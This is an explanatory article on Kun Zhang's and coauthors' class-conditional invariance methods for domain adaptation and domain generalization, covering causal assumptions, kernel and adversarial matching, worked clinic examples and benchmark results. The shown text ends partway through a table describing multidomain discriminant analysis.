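# Kun Zhang's work on class-conditional invariance for domain adaptation and domain generalization

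## Why does it matter whether the label causes the features?

Class-conditional invariance is a machine learning idea for building classifiers that keep working when the data change. A classifier uses features X, such as the pixels of a photograph, to predict a label Y, such as the object in it. Standard training assumes that the classifier will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. This assumption often fails in practice, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a webcam is replaced with a better camera. A common remedy is to transform the features until the old and new data look alike overall. Class-conditional invariance requires them to look alike within each class, so that the transformed features of cats in the old data resemble those of cats in the new data.

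Kun Zhang joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and is a professor of philosophy there, with an affiliation in machine learning. The university's profile *Kun Zhang* lists causal discovery, the inference of causes and effects from data, as a main interest. Between 2016 and 2019, he and several groups of coauthors published three methods built on class-conditional invariance, all of which rest on the causal claim that in many classification tasks the label produces the features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) and *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) use kernel methods, which compare data points through a fixed similarity function. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a deep network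 end to end, from raw image to predicted class.

### Domains and how they differ

A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) of features X and labels Y, for example over the photos from one camera or the patients of one hospital. A classifier is trained on labelled data from one or more source domains and then used on a target domain. In domain adaptation, unlabelled data from the target domain is also available during training. In domain generalization, the training data comes from several source domains and includes nothing from the target domain.

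Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) describes the features regardless of label. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label once one knows the features, which is what a classifier estimates. P(Y) gives the class proportions, and P(X|Y) describes how the features vary within each class. Covariate shift means that P(X) changes between domains while P(Y|X) stays the same, and much of the early work on domain adaptation assumed it. Conditional shift means that P(X|Y) changes. If P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, the term is generalized target shift, which comes from Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*. ("Target" in that name is an older word for the label and has nothing to do with the target domain.)

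Li and colleagues illustrate conditional shift with rotated digits, treating each angle as a domain. A tilted 7 has different pixels from an upright one, so P(X|Y) depends on the angle. P(Y|X) is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a 6 rotated far enough looks like a 9.

### Independence of cause and mechanism

Both factorisations hold for every joint distribution, so probability theory alone gives no reason to prefer one, but causal knowledge does. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which Zhang coauthored, assumes that the process generating a cause and the mechanism turning it into an effect carry no information about each other. If C is the cause and E is the effect, a change in P(E|C) then gives no reason to expect a change in P(C), or the reverse. In the paper's biological example, gene splicing, genomic sequences differ between species but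 the basic splicing mechanism is plausibly the same, so a model of it might carry over from one species to another.

This is a postulate about how nature works, not a theorem, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences both cause and effect. Data collection can also violate it, because selecting cases according to a common effect of C and E changes both P(C) and P(E|C) in the resulting dataset. Schölkopf and colleagues credit this scenario to work by Amos Storkey.

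Now let the label be the cause. Someone intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the hand leaves an image. P(Y) and P(X|Y) are then the two parts that change separately, and the other two quantities both depend on them:

P(X) = Σ P(X|Y=y) · P(Y=y), summed over the classes y

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

When the label causes the features, a change in P(Y) or P(X|Y) usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). The covariate shift assumption, that only P(X) changes, therefore usually fails. But unlabelled data from the target domain can help, because it shows how P(X) has changed, which is evidence about the change in P(Y|X) that can't be observed without labels.

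If the features cause the label, unlabelled data lose that value because P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to a labelled training set, is pointless in this case. They supported the hypothesis by reanalysing results from three earlier studies. For domain adaptation, Gong and colleagues point out that when X causes Y and P(Y|X) changes, one can hardly correct the classifier unless the change takes some special form, such as random flipping of labels.

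### A worked example with one symptom

Let Y = 1 mean that a patient at a clinic has flu, and x = 1 that the patient coughs. Half of the patients have flu. Of those with flu 80% cough, and of the rest 20%. Bayes' rule gives the probability of flu in a patient who coughs:

P(Y=1|x=1) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

The table compares this clinic with three others.

| Clinic | Patients with flu | Coughing, among flu patients | Coughing, among the rest | Coughing overall | Flu, among those who cough |
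|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Smoke in the air | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Flu epidemic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Milder flu and smoke | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Smoke changes only how patients without flu behave, and the epidemic changes only the class proportions. Either way P(X) and P(Y|X) move together.

Suppose a doctor knows the original clinic well but knows only that 68% of patients at a new clinic cough. If only the class proportions have changed, the share π of flu patients must satisfy 0.2 + 0.6π = 0.68. So π is 0.8, and a cough now means flu with probability 0.94. If instead the extra coughing comes entirely from patients without flu, 56% of them must cough, and the probability drops to 0.59. Under covariate shift it would still be 0.80. The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so choosing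 between the answers requires an assumption about how the data arose.

Some methods learn a representation T(X), the features they compute from the raw input and pass to the classifier. Marginal matching makes P(T(X)) the same in all domains and ignores the labels. The clinic in the last row of the table has the same overall share of coughing patients as the original clinic, yet a cough means flu with probability 0.60 in one and 0.80 in the other. Equal P(T(X)) therefore does not guarantee equal P(Y|T(X)). Gong and colleagues objected that earlier methods had simply assumed it did.

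Marginal matching can even do harm. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two domains that differ only in class proportions, with 50% positive cases in the source and 90% in the target. If T(X) has the same distribution in both, the classifier has to predict "positive" equally often in both. A classifier that labels the source cases correctly will then call half of the target cases positive, so its accuracy there can be at most 60%. (The paper prints 20%, apparently a slip.) A classifier trained on the source data without matching would have transferred without trouble.

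Class-conditional matching makes P(T(X)|Y) the same in all domains. If P(Y) is also the same, then the joint distribution of T(X) and Y is the same, and so is P(Y|T(X)). If P(Y) differs, as in the epidemic, the classifier only needs to be corrected for the change in class proportions.

### Measuring the gap between domains

Either kind of matching needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns each data point x into a list of kernel features ψ(x), averages the lists within each sample, and takes the distance between the two averages:

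MMD(P, Q) = ‖ E_P[ψ(X)] − E_Q[ψ(X)] ‖

With ψ(x) = x, this is the difference between two means, for instance 0.10 between the original clinic and the smoky one. Richer features also capture differences in spread and shape. Gong and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, for which the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, but we don't have to compute them, because the squared MMD can be calculated from the average similarity between pairs of points.

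A domain discriminator serves a similar purpose to MMD in a neural network. It is a second network that takes T(X) and outputs the probability that the example came from each domain. Training adjusts the discriminator to identify the domain and adjusts T to prevent it from doing so. Li and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator, this training reaches its optimum exactly when T(X) has the same distribution in every domain, so that the discriminator can only assign equal probabilities. In practice, training may stop well short of that optimum. Applying MMD or a discriminator to all the data at once gives marginal matching, and applying it within each class gives class-conditional matching.

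### Do pictures cause their labels?

The causal direction is clear for flu and handwriting, but less so for most image collections, where a person wrote the label after looking at the picture. This suggests that X causes Y. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this point in a dialogue between two fictional graduate students. One of them, Eric, contradicts Schölkopf by name, arguing that most supervised learning predicts human annotations from pixels, and that several annotators often check each image so that the label follows almost deterministically from it. P(Y|X) should then be stable across domains, so plain pooled training on all the source data with no matching term (also called empirical risk minimization) should do well. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents this as the direct opposite of the view that the label comes first.

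It matters because class-conditional matching is the wrong requirement if Eric is right. In an appendix, Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where the features are discrete, the label is a fixed function of them with some random flips, and only P(X) changes between domains. The raw features give a stable P(Y|X), but P(X|Y) differs for almost every pair of feature distributions, so strict class-conditional matching would discard those features.

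The reply is that the object's class existed before the picture. The animal was a cat before anyone photographed it and typed "cat". In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2015), Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf took the label to be the cause in most classification problems, and gave medical diagnosis and digit recognition as typical examples. Li and colleagues also treat object classes as causes of image features. On this view, the class causes the image, and the image causes the annotation. If annotators are nearly always right, the annotation is a copy of the class, and P(X|Y) is nearly the same whether Y is the class or the annotation. The reply is weaker where annotators make systematic mistakes, or where the label is only their judgement, as when they rate photographs for beauty. Some labels are not read off the image at all, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray.

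The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about clear photographs. A clear picture of a cow gets the same label in any domain, so P(Y|X) is stable whether or not the label causes the features. But a classifier works with T(X), which discards detail. In the opening example of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, against 90% from another. If T(X) records only the background, P(Y|T(X)) can differ between the countries even though every annotator follows the same rule. Some further condition on T is therefore needed, though this does not show that class-conditional matching is the right one.

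### Zhang's earlier methods

Zhang had already worked on the case where the label causes the features before the three methods appeared. To handle a change in class proportions alone, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues weighted each source example according to its class, choosing the weights so that the reweighted source data reproduce the target domain's P(X). The doctor who solved for π did the same with one symptom. For changes within classes, they assumed that each feature is only shifted and rescaled in each class, from x to a(y)·x + b(y). This restriction makes it possible to recover the target domain's P(X|Y) from unlabelled data. It is also the method's main weakness because, as Gong and colleagues observe, many features are very noisy or do not match after any shift and rescaling.

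With several source domains, one can drop that restriction. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf assume that each class's feature distribution in the target domain is a weighted mixture of the same class's distributions in the source domains. This is plausible if the domains differ in only a few conditions, such as lighting and camera angle, and the source domains cover enough of the variation. They choose the mixture weights and class proportions that minimise the MMD between the constructed P(X) and the observed target P(X). They prove that an exact match recovers both P(Y) and P(X|Y) if the possible changes in different classes are linearly independent, so that a change in one class cannot be mistaken for a change in another. Continuous features with many dimensions usually provide enough information for this, but a single binary symptom does not, because one overall percentage cannot determine several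 unknowns.

Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf's experiments gave mixed support. On product reviews, combining the source classifiers with the estimated weights reached 51.7% accuracy, against 48.4% for pooled training of a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier. But they had built the target domain by sampling from the source domains class by class, so the mixture assumption was almost guaranteed to hold. Object recognition was a fairer test, with ten categories and four image collections, each of which served in turn as the target domain. The combination beat pooled training by 12.7 percentage points on photos from a digital SLR camera and by 5.7 on webcam photos, but the two methods were within about 0.2 points of each other on the Amazon and Caltech-256 images. The researchers warned that the mixture assumption might fail for some features, particularly very noisy ones, and that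 finding a suitable representation of the data would help.

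## How can classes be matched when the new domain has no labels?

A year after the mixture method, Gong and colleagues returned to the case of one labelled source domain. They looked for a projection of the data that leaves out features whose distribution within a class differs between the domains, and they called the remaining features conditional invariant components. The target data has no labels, so the two domains cannot be compared class by class.

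### Choosing features and class weights together

Each data point has D raw features. The representation is T(X) = WᵀX, where W is a D × d matrix, so each of the d new features is a weighted sum of the raw ones. The columns of W have length one and are perpendicular (WᵀW = I). This constraint keeps the new features from duplicating one another and rules out W = 0, which would make any two domains match.

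Write P_s for the source domain and P_t for the target domain. The unlabelled target data reveal only the overall distribution P_t(WᵀX). Gong and colleagues therefore reweight the source classes, as in the 2013 method, and compare the result with the target data. Each source example of class y gets the weight

β(y) = P_new(y) / P_s(y)

where P_new(y) is a candidate for the share of class y in the target domain. In the flu epidemic, where the share of flu patients rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the correct weights are 1.6 for source patients with flu and 0.4 for the rest. The remaining mismatch is a squared MMD:

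J(W, β) = ‖ E_s[β(Y) ψ(WᵀX)] − E_t[ψ(WᵀX)] ‖²

The second average needs no labels. Training adjusts W and β to make J small. If the class proportions are the same in both domains, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to domain invariant projection, an earlier form of marginal matching.

Why should a match between overall distributions tell us anything about the classes? When J = 0, the differences within the classes add up to zero:

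Σ [ P_new(c) · P_s(WᵀX|c) − P_t(c) · P_t(WᵀX|c) ] = 0, summed over the classes c

Each bracket is the change in one class, combining how common the class is with how its features are distributed. Theorem 1 assumes, much as the proof for the mixture method did, that these changes can't offset each other. For any κ_c and λ_c that are not both zero, the functions κ_c · P_s(WᵀX|c) + λ_c · P_t(WᵀX|c), one per class, must be linearly independent, leaving aside any that are zero. Linearly independent functions can't sum to zero, so every bracket must be zero. Summing a bracket over all feature values gives P_new(c) = P_t(c), so matching the marginals recovers the class proportions. It follows that P_s(WᵀX|c) = P_t(WᵀX|c), so the distribution within each class is recovered too.

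The theorem also excludes "trivial" projections, for which the class distributions of WᵀX are linearly dependent. With two classes, a trivial projection gives both the same distribution, so it is useless for telling them apart.

### When two classes trade places

The whole argument depends on the independence condition, which one can't check without target labels. Suppose two classes are equally common, and in the source domain the projected features of class 1 lie close to −1 and those of class 2 close to +1. In the target domain, these positions are swapped. Both domains then contain the same two clusters of the same size, so J = 0 with all weights equal to 1, and a classifier trained on the source data gets every target label wrong. This example violates the condition because the change in class 1 is the negative of the change in class 2.

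Unequal class proportions would not reveal the swap. If the cluster at +1 holds 70% of the target data, the method can set P_new(2) to 0.7 and reach J = 0 again, even though those points belong to class 1.

Theorem 2 measures how close a two-class problem is to this situation. Let Δ₀ and Δ₁ be the changes in the two classes, expressed as kernel averages, and let θ be the angle between them. Then J = ‖Δ₀ + Δ₁‖². Let d be the squared MMD between the joint distributions of features and label, which is what one would really like to make small. Gong and colleagues prove that

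d ≤ J, if 0 < θ ≤ π/2

d ≤ 2J / sin²θ, if π/2 < θ < π

When the two changes point in roughly the same direction, their sum can be small only if both are small. As the angle θ between them approaches 180°, a small J becomes weaker evidence that both are small. The factor 2/sin²θ in the bound is about 2.7 at 120° and 66 at 170°, and there is no bound at 180°, which is the case of the swap.

Gong and colleagues argue that such cancellation is common when the features cause the label and rare when the label causes the features. That is plausible for a fixed set of features, but it doesn't follow from the independence of cause and mechanism, which concerns P(Y) and P(X|Y), not how two classes change relative to each other. The search over W makes cancellation more of a concern because it favours any projection with a small J, including one where the changes happen to cancel. The theorem also doesn't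 guarantee accuracy, because the bound on a classifier's target error uses a stricter distance between the joint distributions. The researchers substitute MMD, which is easier to compute, but a small MMD doesn't guarantee that the stricter distance is small.

### Allowing each class to shift and stretch

Strictly invariant features may be scarce or carry little information about the label. Gong and colleagues therefore add a more permissive version, conditional transferable components, which applies the shift and rescaling of the 2013 method only to the projected features of the source data. Unrestricted shifts and rescaling could make almost any features match, so a penalty keeps the scales near 1 and the shifts near 0. The penalty is ten times as strong on the scales as on the shifts, because the researchers found that class distributions usually shift more than they change in scale.

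Nothing so far makes the chosen features useful for prediction. For that there is one more term, computed on the source data:

ε · Tr[L(K + nεI)⁻¹]

Here K holds the similarities between the n transformed source points, L holds the similarities between their labels, and ε is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments). The term is small when kernel regression can easily predict the labels from the transformed features. Minimising it favours a W that keeps the information X contains about Y.

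The optimisation alternates between three steps, each holding the other quantities fixed. Quadratic programming finds the class weights. A conjugate gradient search over d-dimensional subspaces then updates W, keeping its columns perpendicular, and an ordinary conjugate gradient search updates the shifts and scales. After these steps have been repeated, a support vector machine trained on the weighted, transformed source data classifies the target data. The problem is not convex in W, so the search can end at a poor projection. For the strictly invariant version, however, the researchers prove that, whatever W the search ends at, the estimated class weights bring J close to the best possible value for that W as the sample sizes grow.

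### From toy data to WiFi signals

A toy problem with two features shows why the weights matter. Class 1 makes up 50% of the source data and 80% of the target data. The first feature has the same distribution within each class in both domains, while the second feature's mean in class 1 shifts from 3 to 4. Marginal matching gives a squared MMD of 0.077 for the first feature and 0.024 for the second, so it would wrongly select the second. With class weights, the values are 0.0002 and 0.064, so the first feature is selected.

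In simulations with ten features, marginal matching became less accurate as class proportions differed more between domains, while the weighted method stayed accurate. Marginal matching was slightly better when the proportions hardly changed, because estimating the weights adds noise. In a separate simulation with equal proportions, the version with shifts and scales beat marginal matching once it used more than four projected features.

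For real images, Gong and colleagues used the Office-Caltech collections, the same four sources of photographs as in the mixture experiments. The largest gain over a plain support vector machine was from webcam to SLR photos, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 94.3%. Marginal matching already achieved much of that gain, scoring 88.5%, or 91.7% in a variant that also encourages tight clusters. Across the nine transfers reported, one of the two versions with shifts and scales came first seven times, usually by less than three points. The clustering variant won the other two, Caltech-256 to Amazon (58.7% against 58.1%) and Caltech-256 to SLR (61.2% against 59.2%).

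The WiFi task was to locate a device in a hallway from the strength of the signals it receives, and an answer within 3 metres counted as correct. For transfer between two different devices in the first hallway, the new method raised accuracy from 60.0% without adaptation to 87.0%, though the 2013 method already reached 84.4%. Its lead was clearer in the second hallway, where it reached 87.7%, against 77.4% for the 2013 method and 78.5% for marginal matching. The researchers tuned the WiFi settings, including the number of projected features, on a very small part of the test domain. Such tuning normally requires labels, which the method is supposed to do without. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, asked whether the competing methods had been given the same advantage.

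Gong and colleagues credit the gains on both real datasets mainly to the shift and rescaling, noting that class proportions differed only slightly between the image collections. The support for the class weights therefore comes from artificial data. Another ICML reviewer had asked for the change in class proportions to be measured on the real datasets. Reviewers also doubted the term that preserves label information, and the results support that doubt. Adding the term to the version with shifts and scales raised accuracy in only 4 of the 15 real-data tasks.

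### Using trusted features to expose a swap

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later studied this swap in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*. They define a label-flipping feature as one whose correlation with some class is positive in one domain and negative in the other. They prove that marginal matching can select such features and permute the classes even when it matches the distributions perfectly. To avoid this, they use several labelled source domains to check directly which features stay the same within each class, and assume that these features also stay the same in the target domain.

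With features of this kind, the class weights can be calculated as the doctor did in the clinic example, using a classifier's predictions instead of coughs. The classifier's error rates on each source class determine how often it would predict each class under any given proportions, so one can solve for the proportions that fit its predictions on the target data. Wu and colleagues bound the target error by the sum of the weighted source error, the error in the weights and any remaining change within the classes. In a simulation where one class fell from 50% of cases to 10%, the weights raised the accuracy of class-conditional matching from 75.7% to 90.4%. But when no invariant features existed, weights estimated this way cut the accuracy of marginal matching from 87.6% to 54.3%.

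Trusted features can also reveal that some other classifier has failed. Let g be a classifier built on them and h any other classifier. If the class proportions have not changed, then

target error of h ≥ source error of h + (disagreement of h and g in the target − their disagreement in the source) − 2 × source error of g

and everything on the right can be measured without target labels. Suppose that h and g both make 5% errors on the source data, where they disagree on 8% of cases, but that they disagree on 60% of the target data. Then h must be wrong on at least 47% of the target data. The bound is only as good as g. It was too loose to be useful in a simulation where g was right about 80% of the time, but it followed the true accuracy closely on rotated digits, where g was right more than 90% of the time.

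Wu and colleagues then build the check into training. Their JointDIP algorithm matches the joint distribution of the new and trusted features across the source and target, using the trusted features in place of the missing labels. In the swap, new-feature values near +1 occur with trusted features typical of class 2 in the source but class 1 in the target, so the joint distributions don't match. The researchers prove that exact joint matching makes the new features invariant within each class if the features are linear, the classes are equally common, and the trusted features have a different mean in every class.

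The table gives target accuracy in per cent. Marginal and joint matching used a single source domain, except on the tumour images, where they used all the source domains.

| Data | Plain pooled training | Marginal matching | Class-conditional matching | Joint matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without invariant features | 54.4 | 87.6 | 55.9 | 86.8 |
| Simulation with label-flipping features | 75.3 | 34.5 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
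| Rotated digits with a label-flipping white bar | 88.7 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| Faces, smiling or not, with altered colour | 77.2 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 87.3 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 70.3 | 81.2 | 71.1 | 82.7 |

Marginal matching is better than the 34.5% suggests, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose a single source domain whose flipping features disagreed with the target. Matching against all the sources at once gave 82.0%. On the tumour images, the only ones in the table with a natural shift, joint matching gained 1.5 points, but the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 5 to 8 points. Results were mixed on drawings, photographs and other pictures of furniture and mammals. Joint matching was 6 points more accurate than marginal matching on paintings and 10 points less accurate on infographics.

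### Does an invariant representation exist?

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, object that all such work, including that of Gong and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and invariant risk minimization, assumes a suitable transformation exists without constructing it. The objection is a little too broad, since both groups give algorithms that search for the transformation, and Wu and colleagues describe a causal model in which it exists because some effects of the label remain undisturbed. But someone with a new dataset usually cannot tell whether that model applies.

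Zhang has moved away from the assumption that the label causes all the features. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2025), Ng, Li and colleagues, including Zhang, learn hidden variables and sort them into causes of the label, effects of the label and other causes of those effects. Their first identification result requires many domains, more than 2n for n hidden variables, and the data must vary in enough different ways across them.

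Goddard and Xiang work with measured variables and ask for less invariance. They split the probability of a label into a rule that is the same in every domain and a quantity that may vary but can be estimated without labels. Suppose that a patient's age affects the risk of flu, and that this effect differs from town to town. Coughing depends on flu and age in the same way everywhere. If 80% of forty-year-olds with flu cough and 20% of those without, and 68% of the forty-year-olds at a new clinic cough, then 80% of them have flu. This is the doctor's calculation again, now carried out separately at each age x:

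P_t(Y=1|x) = (E_t[cough|x] − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

where g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the shares of patients who cough with and without flu.

The label's own causes and most other features may now change freely. The method still needs some class-conditional invariance. With L classes, it requires L − 1 effects of the label whose mechanisms never change, and measurements of those effects' other direct causes. The final classifier uses only features that the label does not influence. At the clinic, it would predict flu from age and use coughs only for calibration. The search for suitable variables grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the method impractical for raw pixels.

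Goddard and Xiang simulated two-class data in which the label's causes had very different effects in the test domain. Their method reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. They also tested it on a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device with known causal relations, by classifying the brightness of a green light as low, medium or high. The neural network version of their method performed best whichever of the three domains they held out. They did not compare their method with any class-conditional matching method.

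## How is the idea extended to domains never seen in training?

Domain generalization lacks the unlabelled target data that Gong and colleagues relied on, but it has several labelled source domains, so one can compare cats in one domain directly with cats in another. If two classes swap feature distributions between two source domains, the labels reveal it. The remaining uncertainty is about the unseen target domain, where features that keep the same distribution within each class across the source domains may still change.

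*Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018) uses kernels to find a projection that makes each class's distribution similar across the source domains while keeping different classes apart. Zhang was not one of its five authors, but he worked with all of them on the deep network published the same year.

### A game between features and discriminator

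Suppose there are C source domains. The discriminator outputs C probabilities D¹, …, D^C, which add up to one. The value of the game is

V = Σ E_m[ log D^m(T(X)) ], summed over the source domains m

where E_m is the average over domain m. V is close to zero when the discriminator gives high probability to the correct domain, and strongly negative when it doesn't. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and adjusts T to lower it.

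Hold T fixed for a moment, and let p_m(t) be the density of the representation t in domain m. Li and colleagues show that the best discriminator outputs

D^m(t) = p_m(t) / Σ p_k(t), summed over the source domains k

So if t is three times as common in the first domain as in the second and never occurs elsewhere, the outputs are 0.75, 0.25 and zeros. Putting this discriminator back into V gives

U(T) = −C log C + C · JSD(P_1, …, P_C)

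Here P_m is the distribution of T(X) in domain m. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the average of the C distributions and measures how far each lies from it:

JSD = (1/C) Σ KL(P_m ‖ average)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is zero if its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. U(T) therefore reaches its minimum, −C log C, only when all the distributions coincide. At the other extreme, where the domains don't overlap, U(T) is 0. Work on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that separates generated images from real ones, had already established the same result for two distributions.

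The flu example shows why one should play this game within each class. Suppose the two source domains are the original clinic and the one with milder flu and smoke. Half of all patients cough at each clinic, so a discriminator that sees only whether a patient coughs can do no better than output 0.5 when it is given patients of both classes. U is then at its minimum of −2 log 2, or −1.386. Among flu patients, however, 80% cough at the original clinic and 60% at the other. The best discriminator for this class assigns a coughing patient to the original clinic with probability 0.57 and a patient without a cough with probability 0.33. This gives a U of −1.338, slightly above the minimum, so training can lower it by changing T.

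### The four parts of the network

The feature extractor computes T(X) from the pixels, and the other three parts all take T(X) as input. The classifier predicts the label. Each class has its own discriminator, which is trained only on images of that class and outputs probabilities for the source domains. One more discriminator is trained on images of all classes, weighted so that every class counts equally within each domain. With five classes, the feature extractor therefore feeds seven small networks. For photographs, Li and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classification network, as the feature extractor and gave each discriminator three fully connected layers.

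The total loss is

R = L_cla + λ · (Σ V_j + V_bal), summed over the classes j

L_cla is the ordinary classification loss, V_j the value of the game within class j, and V_bal its value on the class-balanced data. The constant λ sets the weight of matching relative to classification. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the classifier to lower R, and the discriminators to raise it. Without L_cla, the feature extractor could minimize the value of every game by giving all images the same representation.

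Ordinary training software lowers one loss for the whole network, but here the feature extractor and the discriminators have opposite objectives. Li and colleagues solve this by placing a gradient-reversal layer, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), between the feature extractor and the discriminators. The layer has no parameters and passes T(X) forward unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter, by −1. If blur helps a discriminator recognise webcam images, for example, training makes the discriminator use blur more and the feature extractor record less of it. The classifier's gradient does not pass through the layer, so information about blur can survive if it is useful enough for predicting the class.

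*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced a widely used benchmark, calls the method C-DANN, short for class-conditional domain-adversarial neural network. The paper's one-line definition mentions only the matching within classes, not the class-balanced discriminator.

### Why add a class-balanced discriminator?

Matching each class separately should be enough in theory. In practice, some classes have few images in some domains, and a discriminator with many parameters can memorise those images. Its gradient then reflects their peculiarities instead of differences between the domains. A discriminator trained on all the classes has much more data.

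An ordinary domain discriminator isn't enough, because it would penalise a feature for differences in class proportions between domains, as marginal matching does. In the flu epidemic, it would penalise coughing because 68% of patients cough, compared with 50% at the original clinic.

Li and colleagues therefore give each image of class j the weight

N / (L · N_j)

where N is the number of images in the domain, N_j the number of those in class j, and L the number of classes. In a domain with 100 images and five classes, a class of 40 images gets weight 0.5 and a class of 10 gets weight 2, so each has a total weight of 20. During the epidemic, flu patients would get 0.625 and the others 2.5. The weighted share of coughing patients is then 50% at both clinics, and the discriminator has no difference to detect. Gong and colleagues also weighted classes, but to reproduce the unknown proportions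 of the target domain. These weights make the proportions equal and require only the source labels.

The class-balanced discriminator can't replace the others, because changes in different classes can still cancel out, as they do at the clinic with milder flu and smoke. The extra data also help less with rare classes than you would expect from the totals, because giving ten images double weight doesn't add any new images.

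*Domain Generalization via Entropy Regularization* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) later pursued the same invariance within classes by adding an entropy term to adversarial training. Zhang was not a coauthor of this paper either.

### The causal assumption behind each part

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Nevin Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a causal model that fits this design. (Nevin Zhang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is not Kun Zhang.) Two sets of hidden factors produce an image. The core factors are what a person needs to identify the object, such as an animal's shape, and the non-core factors include the background and style. The label causes the core factors through the same mechanism in every domain, while class proportions and non-core factors may vary.

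The method assumes that the feature extractor T can recover the core factors from the pixels and ignore the rest. If it does, P(T(X)|Y) is the same in all domains, which the separate class discriminators test. P(T(X)) can still differ because the class proportions may change, but the class-balanced mixture must be the same, which the remaining discriminator tests. Using an ordinary domain discriminator would instead assume that the core factors have the same overall distribution in every domain, which would require every camera to photograph the same mix of animals.

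Features that depend only on core factors pass all these tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the features depend only on core factors. If cows appear on grass and camels on sand at the same rates in every source camera's photos, the background has the same distribution within each class in every source domain, so no discriminator can use it to tell the domains apart within a class.

The classifier needs a stronger assumption than the others because it applies the same P(Y|T(X)) in every domain, although the causal model allows this probability to change with the class proportions. Nevin Zhang and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained to be optimal in a source domain cannot also be optimal in a target domain where the probability of the label given the core factors is different.

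### Why the guarantee needs balanced classes

Even if the distribution of T(X) within each class stays the same in the target domain, the classifier's probabilities are correct there only if the class proportions also match those used in training. Li and colleagues merge the source domains and describe correcting class imbalances during training so that all classes are equally common. The classes must then be equally common in the target domain too.

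The paper states this condition in two ways. According to the introduction, the target domain must have the same class proportions as the pooled source data, but according to the method description, the classes must be balanced. Which form applies depends on the classification loss. A loss that weights the classes equally requires balanced classes, but the paper also allows a standard unweighted loss, for which the pooled proportions matter.

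When the class proportions differ, Li and colleagues still expect reliable results if features and labels are highly correlated. Suppose a classifier trained on data from clinics where half of the patients have flu gives a coughing patient a flu probability of 0.80. At a clinic where only 10% have flu, the correct probability is 0.31, so the classifier should no longer predict flu. But if a test were positive for 99% of flu patients and 1% of the rest, the correct probability after a positive result would fall only from 0.99 to 0.92, and the prediction would not change.

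Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, give a bound that separates the two ways in which a classifier can fail. Write P_s(c) and P_t(c) for the share of class c in the merged source data and in the target domain. For a bounded loss that changes at most κ times as fast as the features,

target loss ≤ source loss + Σ |P_t(c) − P_s(c)| · (source loss in class c) + κ Σ P_t(c) · W₁(c)

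where both sums run over the classes. W₁(c) is the Wasserstein distance between the features of class c in the two domains, roughly the average distance one would have to move the points to turn one distribution into the other. Perfectly invariant features make every W₁(c) zero, but they leave the term with the class proportions untouched.

That term can be large. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 40% of a rare class and 2% of a common one. If the rare class makes up 10% of the source data, the overall error is 5.8%. If it makes up half of the target data, the error rises to 21%, even though the features within each class haven't changed. The bound gives 22.6%. The term would vanish if the classifier made no errors in either class, which is the favourable case Li and colleagues had in mind. Without target data, one can't estimate the new proportions during training and correct for them.

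### Multidomain discriminant analysis

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis*, return to kernels and allow both P(Y) and P(X|Y) to change between domains. They represent each class in each source domain by its average kernel features, as in MMD. They combine each class's averages across domains into a class mean, weighting each domain by the share of its data that belongs to the class. If a class makes up 20% of one domain and 60% of another, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, regardless of how many images each domain has.

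The method learns a projection from four quantities, all of which it can calculate from the labelled source data:

| Quantity | What it measures | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Average domain discrepancy | Squared MMD between two source domains within one class, averaged over all classes and pairs of domains | Small |
| Within-class scatter | Average squared distance between an example and its class mean | Small |
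| Average class discrepancy | Squared distance between two class means, averaged over all pairs of classes | Large |
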